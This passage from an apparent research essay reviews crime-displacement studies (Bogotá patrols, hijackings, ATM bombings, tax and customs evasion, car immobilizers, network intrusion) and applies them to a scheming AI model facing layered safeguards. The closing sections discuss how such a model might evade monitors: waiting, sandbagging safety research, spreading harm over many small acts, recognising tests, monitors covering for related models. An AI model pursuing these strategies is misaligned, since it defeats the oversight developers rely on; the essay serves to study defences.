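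Offenders more often stayed in the area and changed their method. Some prostitutes began arranging dates with clients so they did not have to go out on the street, where police might see them. Several others worked very late at night or very early in the morning to avoid patrols.

Observers on the street could not count dates arranged in private, so some of the measured fall in prostitution may be prostitution that continued out of sight. Weisburd and colleagues thought the change was probably still a benefit, because it reduced disorder on the street and total prostitution had probably fallen. But the best-designed study of displacement found very little movement in space and a change of method that made the offense harder to detect, and that change counted as a success on the study's main measure.

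### Property crime and violent crime in Bogotá

The largest test took place in Bogotá in 2016, with the city government's permission. In *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 1,919 street segments (the stretches between intersections) to extra police patrols, better city services such as lighting and garbage collection, both, or neither. Police spent about 92 minutes a day on each segment without extra patrols. For eight months, they spent about 77 minutes more per day on each of the 756 segments with extra patrols.

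The 2019 working paper *Place-based interventions at scale* estimates that the two measures prevented about 100 reported crimes on the treated streets and added about 900 on streets within 250 meters. Streets close to extra patrols had, on average, only 0.017 more reported crimes each over the eight months, but there were more than 52,000 such streets.

In *Priority Theme Spotlight*, Santiago Tobón, one of the researchers, explained to Méndez Beck why smaller studies could miss an effect like this. Suppose police prevent all ten crimes at each of 50 hot spots, but the crimes move evenly to the 20 streets around each one. All 500 crimes still take place. The drop of ten crimes at each hot spot is easy to see, but the rise of half a crime on each neighboring street could be mistaken for ordinary variation.

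The citywide totals in the working paper differ sharply by type of crime.

| Reported crimes, citywide | Estimated change over eight months | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All crime | +813 | −583 to +1,720 |
| Property crime | +990 | −167 to +1,769 |
| Violent crime | −177 | −786 to +250 |
| Homicides and sexual assaults only | −60 | −159 to +43 |

Every interval includes zero, so none of these changes is firmly established. There is somewhat better evidence that property crime and violent crime responded differently (p = 0.071) than that either rose or fell. For crime as a whole, the published version rules out a reduction of more than 2%.

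Blattman and colleagues explain the difference by how long a motive lasts. A thief still wants money when there is a patrol on the corner, and people on the next street also carry phones. In the choice model, the thief's other options are nearly as good as the original one. A drunken fight that a patrol prevents may never happen, because the anger passes.

The evidence for displacement depends partly on how the researchers modeled distance. In their main analysis, they recorded only whether a street had any treated street within 250 meters. When they instead counted the treated streets nearby, the estimate for patrols changed sign and became indistinguishable from zero. A conventional analysis, which ignores how treated streets cluster together, would have greatly overstated displacement and made it look highly significant.

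The 75 street segments that received both measures were the closest the experiment came to a layered defense. The estimated fall in reported crime on these streets was 57% in the working paper and 45.6% in the published version, according to CEBCP's *Micro Places*, a summary from a research center on crime policy. Neither measure had a significant effect alone. However, these streets happened to have more crime than the others at the start, and the working paper's result was not significant without adjustments for such differences.

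Blattman and colleagues also roughly projected that if every treated street had received both measures, there would have been 373 fewer crimes on those streets but 664 more in the city as a whole. This projection is at least as uncertain as the estimates it is based on. Still, it illustrates how adding a second layer could look like a great success if crimes were counted only on the treated streets.

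Blattman and colleagues think that earlier reviewers were too confident that benefits spread to nearby areas. The median study of hot spots policing had fewer than 30 treated places in each group, too few to detect a small effect on many surrounding streets. Yet in one well-known meta-analysis, eight of the 13 estimates for nearby areas had p-values below 0.001, a precision that even the Bogotá experiment never reached. Blattman and colleagues recommend treating the direction of the effect on nearby areas as uncertain. Tobón told Méndez Beck that the results did not contradict the consensus, but that it was too soon to have a consensus.

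Weisburd, Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Can increasing preventive patrol in large geographic areas reduce crime?*, reviewed 17 studies of whether patrols across whole beats, precincts or police jurisdictions reduced crime. Displacement is even harder to measure at this scale, because displaced crimes can spread over such a wide area that they can't be distinguished from normal fluctuations in crime.

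### What the crime counts leave out

Most of this evidence is about crime moving from place to place. Of the 38 studies in CREST's review that found displacement, 28 found a change of place. Three found a change of method, two after burglary prevention and one after ships became better protected against pirates. Two found that offenders switched to another type of crime. One found a change of target, from homes to businesses, after a scheme to mark household property. One found new perpetrators, port employees in Rotterdam who began to help cocaine traffickers.

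These numbers are low partly because evaluators seldom looked. Only 49 of the 574 observations in Guerette and Bowers' review concerned changes of method, and the study designs were generally too weak to estimate reliably how often such changes happened. Changes of target made up 14% of the observations and changes of time 5%. Evaluators who looked for changes of target or time found them in about a third of cases, compared with 23% for changes of place. A third is probably too high as a general rate, because researchers may look for these changes mainly when they already suspect them. But these figures are not evidence that other kinds of displacement are rarer than movement in space.

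Bowers, Johnson and Hirschfield (2004), in *Closing off opportunities for crime*, tracked how burglars' methods changed over time after gates blocked access to the backs of houses. Burglary fell substantially, and the remaining burglars more often came in through the front or by other routes. A burglar at the front door is presumably easier to see from the street, so the change may have helped neighbors notice. The change took time to appear, and an evaluator who stopped counting after a few months might have missed it.

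Relying on recorded crime is a more serious problem. Police can record only the offenses they see or that somebody reports. In Blattman and colleagues' survey of about 24,000 people in Bogotá, about 27% of victims of crimes other than homicide said they had reported the crime, and another 9% said they had tried and failed. Reporting was highest for vehicle theft, because insurers require a report.

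Crime reports can be used to compare streets even when reporting is low, as long as the reporting rate is the same on each street. If victims report a quarter of thefts everywhere, a street with half as many thefts will also have half as many reports. Blattman and colleagues checked whether people on treated streets were more willing to report crimes, and found no difference. This finding supports the comparison only if offenders kept committing the same kinds of crime, in ways that victims were equally likely to notice.

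Suppose a town has 100 street robberies a year, and victims report 80 of them. Extra patrols then lead half of the robbers to copy bank cards instead, and they commit as many crimes as before. Only one in ten victims of card copying notices and reports it. The police now record 40 robberies and five cases of card copying, so recorded crime has fallen by 44%, although the actual number of crimes is still 100. An evaluator who also checked the next district would find no rise there, and might reasonably conclude that no crime had been displaced.

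Recorded crime can mislead in the opposite direction when people start to pay more attention. The POP Center describes a neighborhood where people believed that a marijuana market had moved to nearby street corners. When officers looked closely, they found that the corner dealers sold heroin, had not come from the marijuana market, and had been there before it opened. Few people had noticed the dealers until complaints about marijuana drew attention to drug dealing more generally. A new monitor could likewise uncover attacks that were already happening but look like displaced ones.

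Even with a complete count of crimes, researchers would still have to judge which changes made matters worse. Barr and Pease introduced the distinction between benign and malign displacement in 1990, and pointed out that society can gain even when every crime is displaced. If a hundred burglars become shoplifters, there may be as many crimes as before but fewer people afraid in their own homes. CREST recommends comparing the harm a measure causes with the harm it prevents, but found that researchers seldom reported this comparison.

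Displacement that looks benign can be malign if the new offense is harder to detect. An employee who switches from taking $500 from the till to taking $50 a week in false refunds does less harm each time. But if the employer would have noticed the missing $500 at once and takes two years to notice the refunds, the refunds cost the employer more than $5,000. To tell benign displacement from malign, a researcher would need to know how many offenses of each type went unnoticed and for how long.

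Full displacement appears to be uncommon for ordinary crime, although the Bogotá estimates do not rule it out for property crime. Researchers have seldom measured whether the crimes that remain are easier or harder to detect.

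## Cases in which offenders changed their method

In a handful of cases, researchers or police have traced offenders from a blocked method to the one they used next. The evidence is often thin, but it usually allows at least a reasonable guess about whether the new method was easier or harder to detect. The answer can depend on when detection happens. For example, a bank always finds out that robbers have blown up its cash machine, but only after they have left.

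### Attackers who don't need to hide

In January 1973, airports in the United States and other countries installed metal detectors, and hijackings fell steeply. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) compares the numbers of hijackings and other hostage-takings from 1968 to 1990. In the three years after the detectors were installed, there were many more of the other incidents, which included kidnappings, sieges of buildings, and seizures of buses, trains and boats. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler think these attacks replaced hijackings because they offered similar rewards, such as ransom, the release of prisoners and extensive news coverage.

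Other hostage-taking might have risen after 1973 anyway. To separate the effect of a policy from such trends, Enders and Sandler's *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993) applied a statistical model to quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. In the model, the number of attacks of each kind depends on the recent numbers of every other kind. Metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but increased other hostage attacks and assassinations. In the long run, fortifying embassies reduced sieges and increased assassinations. According to Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, attacks on American diplomats away from their embassies also increased.

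Heavier punishment was less effective. Enders and Sandler found no noticeable long-term effect from the Reagan administration's "get tough" policy, which included two laws in 1984 and an air raid on Libya in 1986. Attacks on American and British interests rose sharply in the first three months after the raid. In the choice model, a penalty deters only attackers who expect to suffer it and want to avoid it. The model also does not include anger, which may have motivated some of the attacks after the raid.

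The replacement attacks were about as conspicuous as hijackings, since the attackers wanted an audience. But they were probably harder to notice in advance, because a kidnapper on an ordinary street did not have to walk through a checkpoint as a hijacker did. Police also have less time to respond to some of these attacks than others. An embassy siege lasts hours or days, while an assassination may be over in seconds.

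The new attacks could also be deadlier. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler report that kidnappings in the 1970s caused more casualties than hijackings. In an article from the US National Science Foundation, Sandler concluded that the move from attacking facilities to attacking people may have reduced the number of recorded incidents while harming more people. A government that counted only incidents would have missed any such increase in harm.

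The detectors also became less effective over time as terrorists found ways around them, and hijackings rose again between 1978 and 1981. Attackers therefore first responded to this layer of defense by switching to other methods, and some later returned to hijacking.

Gangs that blow up cash machines are just as conspicuous. After a wave of explosive attacks in the Netherlands, the Dutch authorities shut the machines down overnight and moved some to safer places. Finextra's *Dutch cops raid criminal network linked to ATM explosions in Germany* reports that this forced attackers across the border in search of easier targets. Eurojust, the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors, similarly reports that a group suspected of more than ten bombings moved to Germany and Switzerland after Dutch banks took preventive measures.

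Thieves had many other targets in Germany. Protecting every cash machine is harder there because Germany has hundreds of independent savings and loan banks, while the Netherlands has only four banks, according to Insurance Journal (2024). Each of the 16 German states also has its own police force, and the highways provide a quick escape. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports 450 explosive thefts in Germany in 2022, 180 of them in North Rhine-Westphalia, a state on the Dutch border. It also reports that attacks in the Netherlands were falling meanwhile, partly because of the security measures.

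The ATM attackers mainly changed location, but they also changed their method. Europol, the European Union's police agency, reports that attackers increasingly used solid explosives over several years, causing severe collateral damage, in an account carried by Albanian Daily News' *Gang Behind ATM Attacks Taken Down*. It is unclear whether better-protected machines caused that change. The damage can exceed the amount stolen. Eurojust's *Crackdown on criminal network that robbed ATMs in Germany* (2023) describes 31 explosions in Bavaria in which the attackers took about €3.4 million and did about €4 million of damage.

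These attacks are loud, and the police caught many of the attackers. Between January and April 2023, one German state on the Dutch border had 58 explosive thefts, and police arrested 57 Dutch people. Achim Schmitz, who leads the police unit for these cases in North Rhine-Westphalia, told Insurance Journal that officers had at first expected the problem to end once they caught a core group. They went on to arrest hundreds of suspects, but the attacks continued, presumably because new robbers kept replacing those in prison.

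So a move to a more visible method does not always help the defender. Visibility helps when someone can stop the attack in progress, recover what was taken, or deter others by punishing the attackers. The cash machine gangs woke the neighbors but left within a few minutes, before the police could arrive.

### Taxes and customs

People who cheat on taxes and customs duties need to hide it, but their cheating leaves records that economists can study. Ecuador's tax authority compared what companies declared with information from their customers, credit card companies, banks and customs. In 2011 and 2012, it sent almost 8,000 notices to firms that had declared less revenue than these sources showed, asking them to correct their returns. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) traced what the firms did next in *Dodging the Taxman*.

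Only 11% to 19% of the notified firms, depending on the year, filed a corrected return in the following months. About 7% of the emails bounced, and others probably went unread, but the firms also had little to fear. Under Ecuadorian law, the authority could prosecute a firm for ignoring a notice only if an official had delivered it in person, which was too expensive to do for thousands of firms. Many firms evidently doubted that anything would come of the discrepancy the authority had detected.

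The firms that raised their declared revenue also raised their declared costs, by an average of 96 cents for every extra dollar. Since firms pay tax on profit, the higher costs offset nearly all of the extra tax. One notice that Carrillo and colleagues reproduce gives a firm's declared revenue as $190,500 and the authority's figure as $255,300, a gap of $64,800. A firm that responded to this notice as the average firm did would add about $60,000 in revenue and $58,000 in costs, leaving about $2,400 of extra profit to tax.

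The added costs were also harder to check than the missing revenue. The authority had found the missing revenue easily by matching databases, but its data on costs were incomplete. A cost that appeared in no other record could be false or a real payment that nobody else had reported, and the authority could find out only through a full audit. Firms tended to put the new costs in lines that are difficult to verify, most often "Other Administrative Costs".

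Some of these costs may have been real. The authority looked for suspiciously low profit rates when it chose firms to audit, so a firm had a reason to hide both revenue and costs and appear smaller than it was. Once a notice made the firm declare the revenue, it could declare its genuine costs too. Carrillo and colleagues doubt that firms were just correcting honest mistakes, since 28% of those notified had originally declared no revenue. Even so, the 96 cents measures how much of the new revenue firms offset, and an unknown part of that was legitimate.

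The notices also provide an accidental test of what happens when a monitor reveals how much it knows. In the first round, the authority wrote only that it had found a discrepancy. Firms that raised their declared revenue added 36 cents for each dollar of the gap, and 6% of the firms that filed corrections matched the authority's figure exactly. In the next two rounds, the notices gave the figure. Firms that raised their declared revenue then added 93 cents per dollar, and 36% of those that filed corrections matched the figure exactly. The figure was a minimum because it left out some sales, such as those for cash. Many firms apparently admitted only what the authority could already prove. Disclosing the figure increased declared revenue, but it also showed firms the limits of what the authority knew.

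In the Philippines, a customs reform pushed importers toward a route that officials hardly inspected. The government had hired private firms to inspect goods from certain countries before they left port, but exempted shipments worth less than $5,000. Importers avoided inspection by declaring values below the limit. The government lowered the limit to $2,500 in May 1990 and to $500 that November. Yang (2008), in *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, compared imports from the nine countries subject to inspection with imports from all others.

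The importers first changed as little as possible. When the limit fell to $2,500, the share of imports declared just below $2,500 rose sharply, and it dropped again when the limit fell to $500. At the same time, more goods from the inspected countries began to enter through export processing zones, where licensed manufacturers can import materials without paying duty. Shipments to these zones were exempt from the inspections, and Yang expected any checks by customs officers there to be "perfunctory at best".

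| Share of imports by value | Before the reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Declared at $500 to $5,000, inspected countries | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| Declared at $500 to $5,000, other countries | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Sent to duty-free zones, inspected countries | 4.9% | 9.1% |
| Sent to duty-free zones, other countries | 5.2% | 5.7% |

In Yang's regressions, which weight the data somewhat differently, the reform reduced the share of imports using the first route by 1.7 percentage points and increased the share using the zone route by 2.7 points. Yang could not rule out that total duty avoidance stayed the same. Some of the shift may have been legal, because manufacturers could move into a zone and qualify for the exemption. But the shift was larger for products with higher tariffs, which suggests that importers were trying to avoid duties and not just inspections.

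Yang also explains how enforcement can make smuggling worse. Suppose an importer owes duties T and hides a share s of the goods. The importer's net benefit is

Ts − γs² − F

where F is the cost of setting up the method and γ sets how fast the risk and expense grow as the importer hides more. The best share to hide is T / 2γ, which gives a net benefit of T² / 4γ − F. The table applies this to two importers, with invented amounts in thousands of dollars.

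| Method | F | γ | Owes 100: share hidden | Owes 100: net benefit | Owes 50: share hidden | Owes 50: net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shipments, before the reform | 0 | 100 | 50% | 25 | 25% | 6.3 |
| Small shipments, after the reform | 0 | 200 | 25% | 12.5 | 12.5% | 3.1 |
| Duty-free zone | 20 | 60 | 83% | 21.7 | 42% | −9.6 |

Before the reform, both importers use small shipments. Afterwards, the importer who owes $50,000 stays with that method and hides half as much. The importer who owes $100,000 finds it worth paying to get into a zone, where they hide 83% of the goods instead of 50%. Yang found more displacement for products with high tariffs and large import volumes, as the model predicts.

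The bookkeeper turned to the payroll software for the same reason. Once an offender has set up a new method, removing the new safeguard may not make them return to the old one.

Corruption at customs can also move in the other direction. The study *Displacing corruption* found that bribes paid to evade tariffs fell by 60% after a government cut its tariffs. Officials made up part of the loss by extorting money from firms, and the average bribe per transaction rose by 70%. A firm has a reason to complain about extortion but wants to hide a bribe that helps it evade a tariff, so the new bribes were probably easier to discover. They may have been worse for the firms, though, and some began to buy more of their supplies at home.

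### Employees at the port of Rotterdam

When security tightened at the port of Rotterdam, cocaine traffickers turned to people who already had permission to be there. CREST reports that these were employees of port companies or government agencies, who provided information, access cards or a way past security checks. The employees were new perpetrators, but the traffickers had also changed their method, because they were still trying to move cocaine through the same port.

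Help from a port employee is likely to be harder to detect than a break-in. Fences, guards and gates keep out unauthorized people, but they don't stop an employee with a valid card. A container that the employee handles for a trafficker can look like any other. To catch the employee, the port would have to check what authorized people do after they enter, which takes different equipment and much more knowledge of what normal work looks like.

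Recruiting insiders creates new risks for a trafficker, because any employee approached might report the offer, and any who accepts could later confess or make a mistake. CREST found only one study of this kind of displacement, so there is no good estimate of how often security measures lead offenders to recruit insiders, or of how many of these employees get caught.

### Car theft before and after the immobilizer

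Car theft shows how the effect of a single layer can change over time. Until the 1990s, many thieves started cars without a key by hot-wiring them. The electronic immobilizer prevents this by blocking the car's electrical circuits when the key is not in the ignition. The European Union made it mandatory in new cars from October 1998, regardless of each car's risk of theft, so researchers could compare cars built just before and just after it became standard.

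Van Ours and Vollaard (2016), in *The engine immobiliser*, estimated that engine immobilizers reduced car theft by 40%, after allowing for thieves who switched to unprotected cars. Each device cost about €50, and preventing one theft took 34 of them, at a total cost of about €1,700. An earlier version of the study, *The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013), used data on Dutch cars from 1995 to 2008. It estimated that immobilizers reduced the risk of theft by 72% for cars that had them and raised it by about 26% for older cars that did not, though the second figure is imprecise. Displacement to older cars canceled roughly a third of the benefit, and it faded as owners scrapped those cars. Motorcycle theft fell throughout the period, so thieves did not switch to motorcycles in large numbers.

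Some thieves still stole protected cars. In the first years, they could hardly defeat an immobilizer, so they had to steal the key first, usually from the owner's home, a showroom or somewhere else the owner had left it. Van Ours and Vollaard say these methods took more time and effort than hot-wiring and were riskier. Entering a house for the key gave the owner and neighbors extra chances to notice the thief, although a thief who already had the key could drive away just as the owner would. On balance, the immobilizer probably made car theft easier to detect at this stage.

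About ten years after immobilizers came into use, thieves found an electronic way to disable them. They no longer needed the original key, so they no longer risked exposure by going near the owner to steal it. Theft was still harder than it had been before immobilizers, because the new method required preparation and technical knowledge, which kept out many occasional thieves. But the new method was probably quieter than stealing keys.

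It is hard to tell how much this last change mattered. In the Dutch data, immobilizers were about as effective in cars built ten years after the device became standard as in those built earlier. But the data end in 2008, around the time thieves learned the electronic method. A layer that works for ten years prevents many thefts, even if the thieves who eventually get past it are harder to catch.

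Thieves could switch to older cars because, although an immobilizer was not visible from outside, they could usually tell from a car's age and model whether it had one. For example, the Peugeot 205 never had one as standard, and Peugeot replaced it with the 206 in 1998. Cars built just before immobilizers became standard looked much like protected ones, and thieves stole them less often than slightly older cars. That is what one would expect if thieves avoided cars they were unsure about, though Van Ours and Vollaard warn that their data on these cars are too limited for a firm conclusion.

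LoJack, which Ayres and Levitt studied in 1998, was designed to create this uncertainty. It is a hidden transmitter that helps police find a stolen car. Like the safe in Shavell's model, it deters theft in general, including from owners who never bought one.

LoJack is also a different kind of layer from the immobilizer: the immobilizer makes a car harder to steal, while LoJack raises the chance of catching the thief afterwards. A thief who learns to defeat an immobilizer can do so on every car with the same system, but still has to wonder whether each new car has LoJack. LoJack's advantage depends on keeping the transmitter hidden, and would shrink if thieves found a reliable way to tell which cars had one.

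### Computer intrusion

Computer intrusion is the closest human parallel to an attack by a scheming AI model, and AI agents have also broken into systems. Intruders act through software, often need to go unnoticed for months, and face defenders who rely on logs and automated alerts. There are also regular figures on how long intruders go undetected.

The best-known figures on how long intrusions go undetected come from Mandiant, a Google-owned security company that investigates break-ins for its clients. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers investigations in 2025. The median time from the start of an intrusion to its discovery was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, and for North Koreans who obtain IT jobs to get inside companies, it was 122 days. If the chance of discovery were the same every day, these medians would imply a daily chance of about 5% for intrusions in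 general and 0.6% for the two stealthier kinds. After a month, 23% of intrusions in general and 84% of the stealthier kinds would still be undiscovered.

In 52% of the cases, the victim organization found the first evidence itself. In another 34%, an outside party such as a security company or a government agency told the organization, and in the remaining 14% the attackers did. Attackers announce themselves mostly to demand a ransom, and in ransomware cases they told the victim 44% of the time. Attackers who want a ransom need to stay hidden only until they are ready to demand it.

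These figures come from one vendor and leave out undiscovered intrusions, so the true median could be much longer than 14 days. Mandiant's clients are also not a random sample of organizations, because they are victims who had a serious enough problem to hire investigators.

Mandiant's publications differ on why the median rose. *M-Trends 2026*, a summary by one of the company's vice presidents (Kutscher, 2026), attributes the increase to growing sophistication, particularly in evading defenses. The report itself attributes it to the number of espionage and North Korean cases. Espionage groups rose from 8% to 16% of the groups that Mandiant tracked in its cases, while groups seeking money fell from 55% to 41%. That change would raise the median even if no intruder had become better at hiding. The difference matters for displacement because only the first explanation involves attackers changing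 their methods.

Evidence of a change of method is somewhat better for how intruders first get in. Fraudulent email was the way in for 14% of intrusions in 2024 but only 6% in 2025. Over the same period, fraudulent phone calls rose to 11% and became the second most common route. Kutscher says that automated defenses against such emails had improved and that attackers moved to live conversation instead. Phone calls avoid that improved layer because they don't pass through email filters. The employee who answers may become suspicious, but Mandiant considers these calls much harder for automated defenses to stop. The figures count intrusions rather than intruders, so they don't show how many attackers switched methods.

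The stealthiest groups, once inside a network, hide where defenders do not watch. Companies commonly run monitoring software on laptops and servers, but many of the devices that connect a network to the internet cannot run it. Espionage groups have deliberately targeted such devices, according to Kutscher. Intrusions that used one hidden program designed for these devices lasted an average of 393 days. Many organizations delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time these victims discovered the intrusion, they often could not find out how it had started or how much the intruder had taken.

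Other intruders use the tools that administrators already have, which security specialists call "living off the land". The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2023) explained in a warning about hackers backed by the Chinese government that this lets intruders blend in with routine activity and leave less in the logs. According to the US National Security Agency (NSA), such attacks are harder to detect and mitigate because the intruder brings in no malicious code. Antivirus programs that look for known malicious files will not detect these attacks.

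NCSC New Zealand's *Identifying and mitigating Living Off the Land (LOTL) techniques* introduces joint guidance from several governments, based on real incidents and on tests in which their own staff used these techniques to keep undetected access to a network. According to Industrial Cyber's *Transnational cybersecurity agencies publish joint guidance on identifying, mitigating living-off-the-land techniques*, even organizations with fairly mature security have trouble telling this activity from legitimate work. Many others have not adopted the practices that would help them detect it, so attackers can keep using these techniques at little expense.

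The official warnings show that this method exists and is hard to detect, but they do not compare intruders before and after detection of malicious software improved, so they do not establish that the improvement caused intruders to adopt it. Mandiant reports that both criminals and spies use legitimate tools to reduce the chance of detection, so displacement is a plausible explanation. The evidence for it is weaker than the evidence from Ecuador or the Philippines, where researchers could date the new enforcement and measure the response.

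### Where the unwatched alternatives were

In nearly all of these cases, offenders moved to a method that the new safeguard did not cover and that few people were watching. Ecuador's tax authority could check revenue against other records but had only patchy data on costs. Philippine inspectors did not examine goods bound for the duty-free zones, and monitoring software did not run on the devices that spies chose. Even the hostage-takers of the 1970s seized people in places that had no checkpoint.

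Offenders switched to an unwatched method only if it was worth the trouble. Philippine importers could still have avoided inspection by splitting their goods into shipments worth less than $500, but such shipments stayed at about 0.3% of imports, presumably because splitting goods so finely costs too much. How conspicuous the new method was depended on what the offenders needed. Tax evaders, smugglers and spies fail if the authorities notice, so they chose methods that were harder to detect. Hostage-takers wanted publicity, and the cash machine gangs needed only a few minutes' head start, so their new methods could be conspicuous.

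These cases don't show how often a blocked offender turns to a less detectable method, because people study and report cases in which something noticeable happened. If every smuggler in the Philippines had given up in 1990, fewer people would cite the reform as a warning about displacement. Offenders who move to a method that nobody detects also leave no case to study. Yang could measure the goods that entered through the zones because customs officials recorded them, but the data omit any goods that importers began to smuggle in without passing through customs.

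## How far findings about people carry over to a scheming model

Many offenders in the crime studies gave up or changed very little. Some found a new method too much trouble, some did not know how far the police operation reached, and some had acted in a mood that passed. A scheming model might have none of these limits, in which case it would behave more like the tax evaders and spies, who looked for a method that nobody was watching.

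*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives the fullest account of what such a model would want. It describes a model that performs well in training so that it, or other AIs, can gain power later. Carlsmith argues that many different goals could lead a model to do this, because power is useful for most of them. He gives a personal estimate, based on theoretical arguments, of about a 25% chance of this behavior in a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than human level, understands its own situation, and was trained by standard methods on long real-world tasks.

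A scheming model resembles a dishonest employee more than a burglar because it already has legitimate access to the system, as the port employees in Rotterdam did. Google DeepMind relied on this comparison when it argued that its models could not yet scheme successfully. It assumed that the models would get at least as much oversight as human employees, but *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objected that DeepMind had not demonstrated this. Employees have done severe harm under ordinary oversight, and human reviewers probably can't keep up with the amount of work AI produces. People also check a system less carefully as they come to trust it.

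### Effort and habit

A model does not get tired or bored, so effort may carry almost no weight in the choice model. A bookkeeper who minded effort that little would have altered the payroll software from the start. A researcher would then find that the second signature displaced nothing, but only because the bookkeeper had already chosen a theft with a 2% chance of discovery.

Extra work can still expose a model, because the work leaves a record. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, published in February 2026, covers the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would tamper with systems or research in ways that lead to a later catastrophe. According to the report, the model probably can't reason well enough without visible text to work out complex plans repeatedly and keep them hidden. The report also describes limits on how fast data can leave the company's network. If a model tried to copy its weights,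 the numbers that make up a trained model, to an outside server, these limits would slow it down and give employees who watch for unusual traffic more time to notice. A burglar who has to pick a lock similarly gives the neighbors more time to notice.

Carlsmith adds that a schemer has to think about its hidden plan as well as its assigned task, which may hurt its performance. Developers could increase this effect by giving models less time or by making them reason in text that people can read. But future models may not reason in text at all. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and other organizations for *Loss of Oversight* (2026), an AISI report. The experts disagreed about whether models that reason entirely in their internal state will replace today's. If they do, a long hidden plan would no longer leave a long written trace.

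Many human offenders habitually kept to the same places or methods. The people arrested in Jersey City stayed near their homes and acquaintances, and network intruders reuse their tools to save money. A model has no neighborhood, but copies of one model have the same weights, so they tend to act alike in similar situations. Burglars vary, so a new lock stops the clumsy ones even if it doesn't stop the others, whereas a layer that fails against one copy of a model may fail against thousands.

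That similarity can also help the defender. When German police arrested hundreds of cash machine robbers, others took their place, but a developer can retrain or withdraw every copy of a model at once. Anthropic expects that a few unambiguous sabotage attempts could lead it to do so, or to monitor the model much more closely. If a thousand copies attempted sabotage, monitors would also have many more chances to notice an attempt, unless the attempts were so alike that a monitor missed them all.

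Developers often use related models to monitor a model, and these monitors might cover up for it. Anthropic checked whether the models that graded and monitored Claude Opus 4.6 were doing this. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts and saw no signs of deliberate tampering with scores. In a few small tests, Opus 4.6 also did not overlook misbehavior by another copy of itself, although the researchers relied largely on an earlier Claude model to grade those tests.

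### Knowledge, impulse and fear

Crime prevention measures often reduce crime beyond their actual reach because offenders overestimate that reach. A scheming model may be less likely to overestimate its monitors, because developers publish descriptions of them, researchers publish tests of them, and these documents can end up in the model's training data. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, recommended training data filtering, among other measures, in its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. Filtering could keep some of these descriptions out of that data.

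In other respects, a model has less information than a burglar, who can watch a house for a week before breaking in. A model may have access only to its current task, with no memory of the previous one. Anthropic's automated monitoring of its coding tool samples at least 10% of most users' prompts. Even with this information, a model would have trouble telling whether its current session was in the sample.

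The model may also be unsure whether an opportunity to attack is real. Suppose it values an undetected attack at 100 and getting caught at −300, and the chance of detection is 5%. The attack's expected value is then 80. If the model thinks there is a one in four chance that the opportunity is a test in which detection is certain, the overall chance of detection rises to about 29% and the expected value falls to −15. A model that suspected tests in this way might behave well even where nobody was watching, which would be a diffusion of benefits. But UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* warns that leading models are increasingly able to recognize tests and adjust their behavior. A model that could always recognize a test would know when an opportunity was real.

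Impulsive offenses are the least likely to move elsewhere, and patrols in Bogotá may have displaced theft but not violence. A scheming model resembles a thief because its aim lasts. But not every misbehaving model has a lasting aim. Anthropic's report separately considers "context-dependent misalignment", in which a model takes on a dangerous goal in a few unusual situations but does not pursue or hide it in others. A layer that blocks such a model may stop the misbehavior entirely, as a patrol can stop a fight without moving it elsewhere. Evidence that layers stop this kind of misbehavior is therefore weak evidence that they would stop a schemer.

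A model can't go to prison, but a schemer that gets caught may lose its chance of gaining power later. Carlsmith points out that people who catch one can show it to others as a warning and study how it came about. Schemers might therefore avoid all misbehavior until they are extremely confident they won't be caught. As with the bookkeeper, this heavy penalty deters visible attacks but favors well-hidden ones. It deters much less if the model expects its developer to replace it soon, because the model then has little to lose by being caught.

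### Waiting, withholding effort and spreading out harm

Those who hope layered defenses will expose attackers are assuming that a blocked attacker will do something visible. A scheming model has at least three alternatives that would be useless or impractical for most criminals.

Unlike a burglar who needs money, a scheming model can wait, doing honest work indefinitely. Anthropic acknowledges that a model might decide it can't risk getting caught, and either do nothing or do only things that stay unnoticed for many months. Its good behavior would then be weak evidence of good aims, and might even lead the developer to relax the safeguards. Anthropic thinks current models are very unlikely to adopt this strategy without earlier failures that would have revealed the danger.

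Waiting has disadvantages for the model too. It does no harm while it waits, and its honest work may help people build better safeguards. Carlsmith notes that training may keep changing a model's goals even while it is behaving well to protect them. By the time it gets an opportunity to attack, its goals might no longer favor attacking. If there were a 10% chance each month that the developer would retrain or replace the model, the chance that it survived a year unchanged would be 28%. A schemer might still choose to wait if it expected its successors to have similar goals.

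A model can also withhold effort, which AI researchers call sandbagging. A thief gains nothing by working slowly, but a model that wanted AI safety research to fail could gain a lot from it. It might write buggy code or pursue unpromising ideas, and each failure would look like an ordinary mistake. A layer that blocks forbidden actions wouldn't stop this, because none of these actions is forbidden. Monitors may catch the model if it writes about its intentions, but Anthropic concedes that a model may not write about them when the opportunity is obvious and needs no planning. METR had raised a similar concern about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4. It thought the model could in theory do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without Anthropic's tests making this obvious.

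Sandbagging, or deliberately withholding effort, mostly causes delay. In February 2026, people at Anthropic still took part in every critical stage of safety research and reviewed the work often. The company estimated that selective sandbagging was unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed for a particular experiment or safeguard. It expected this protection to weaken as it automated more of the research. A model that sandbags in training also gets less reward wherever people can check the result. For example, people can confirm that a proof is valid and reward the model for finding it, even if they couldn't have written it themselves. Such training discourages sandbagging, though Anthropic thinks the effect only partly carries over to safety research.

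Finally, a model can spread harm over many small acts, as the bookkeeper did by padding expense claims. A bookkeeper can file a limited number of claims, but thousands of copies of a model can work at once. The copies may not need to coordinate if each can recognize the same easy opportunity. A monitor that judges each act separately may find none worth reporting.

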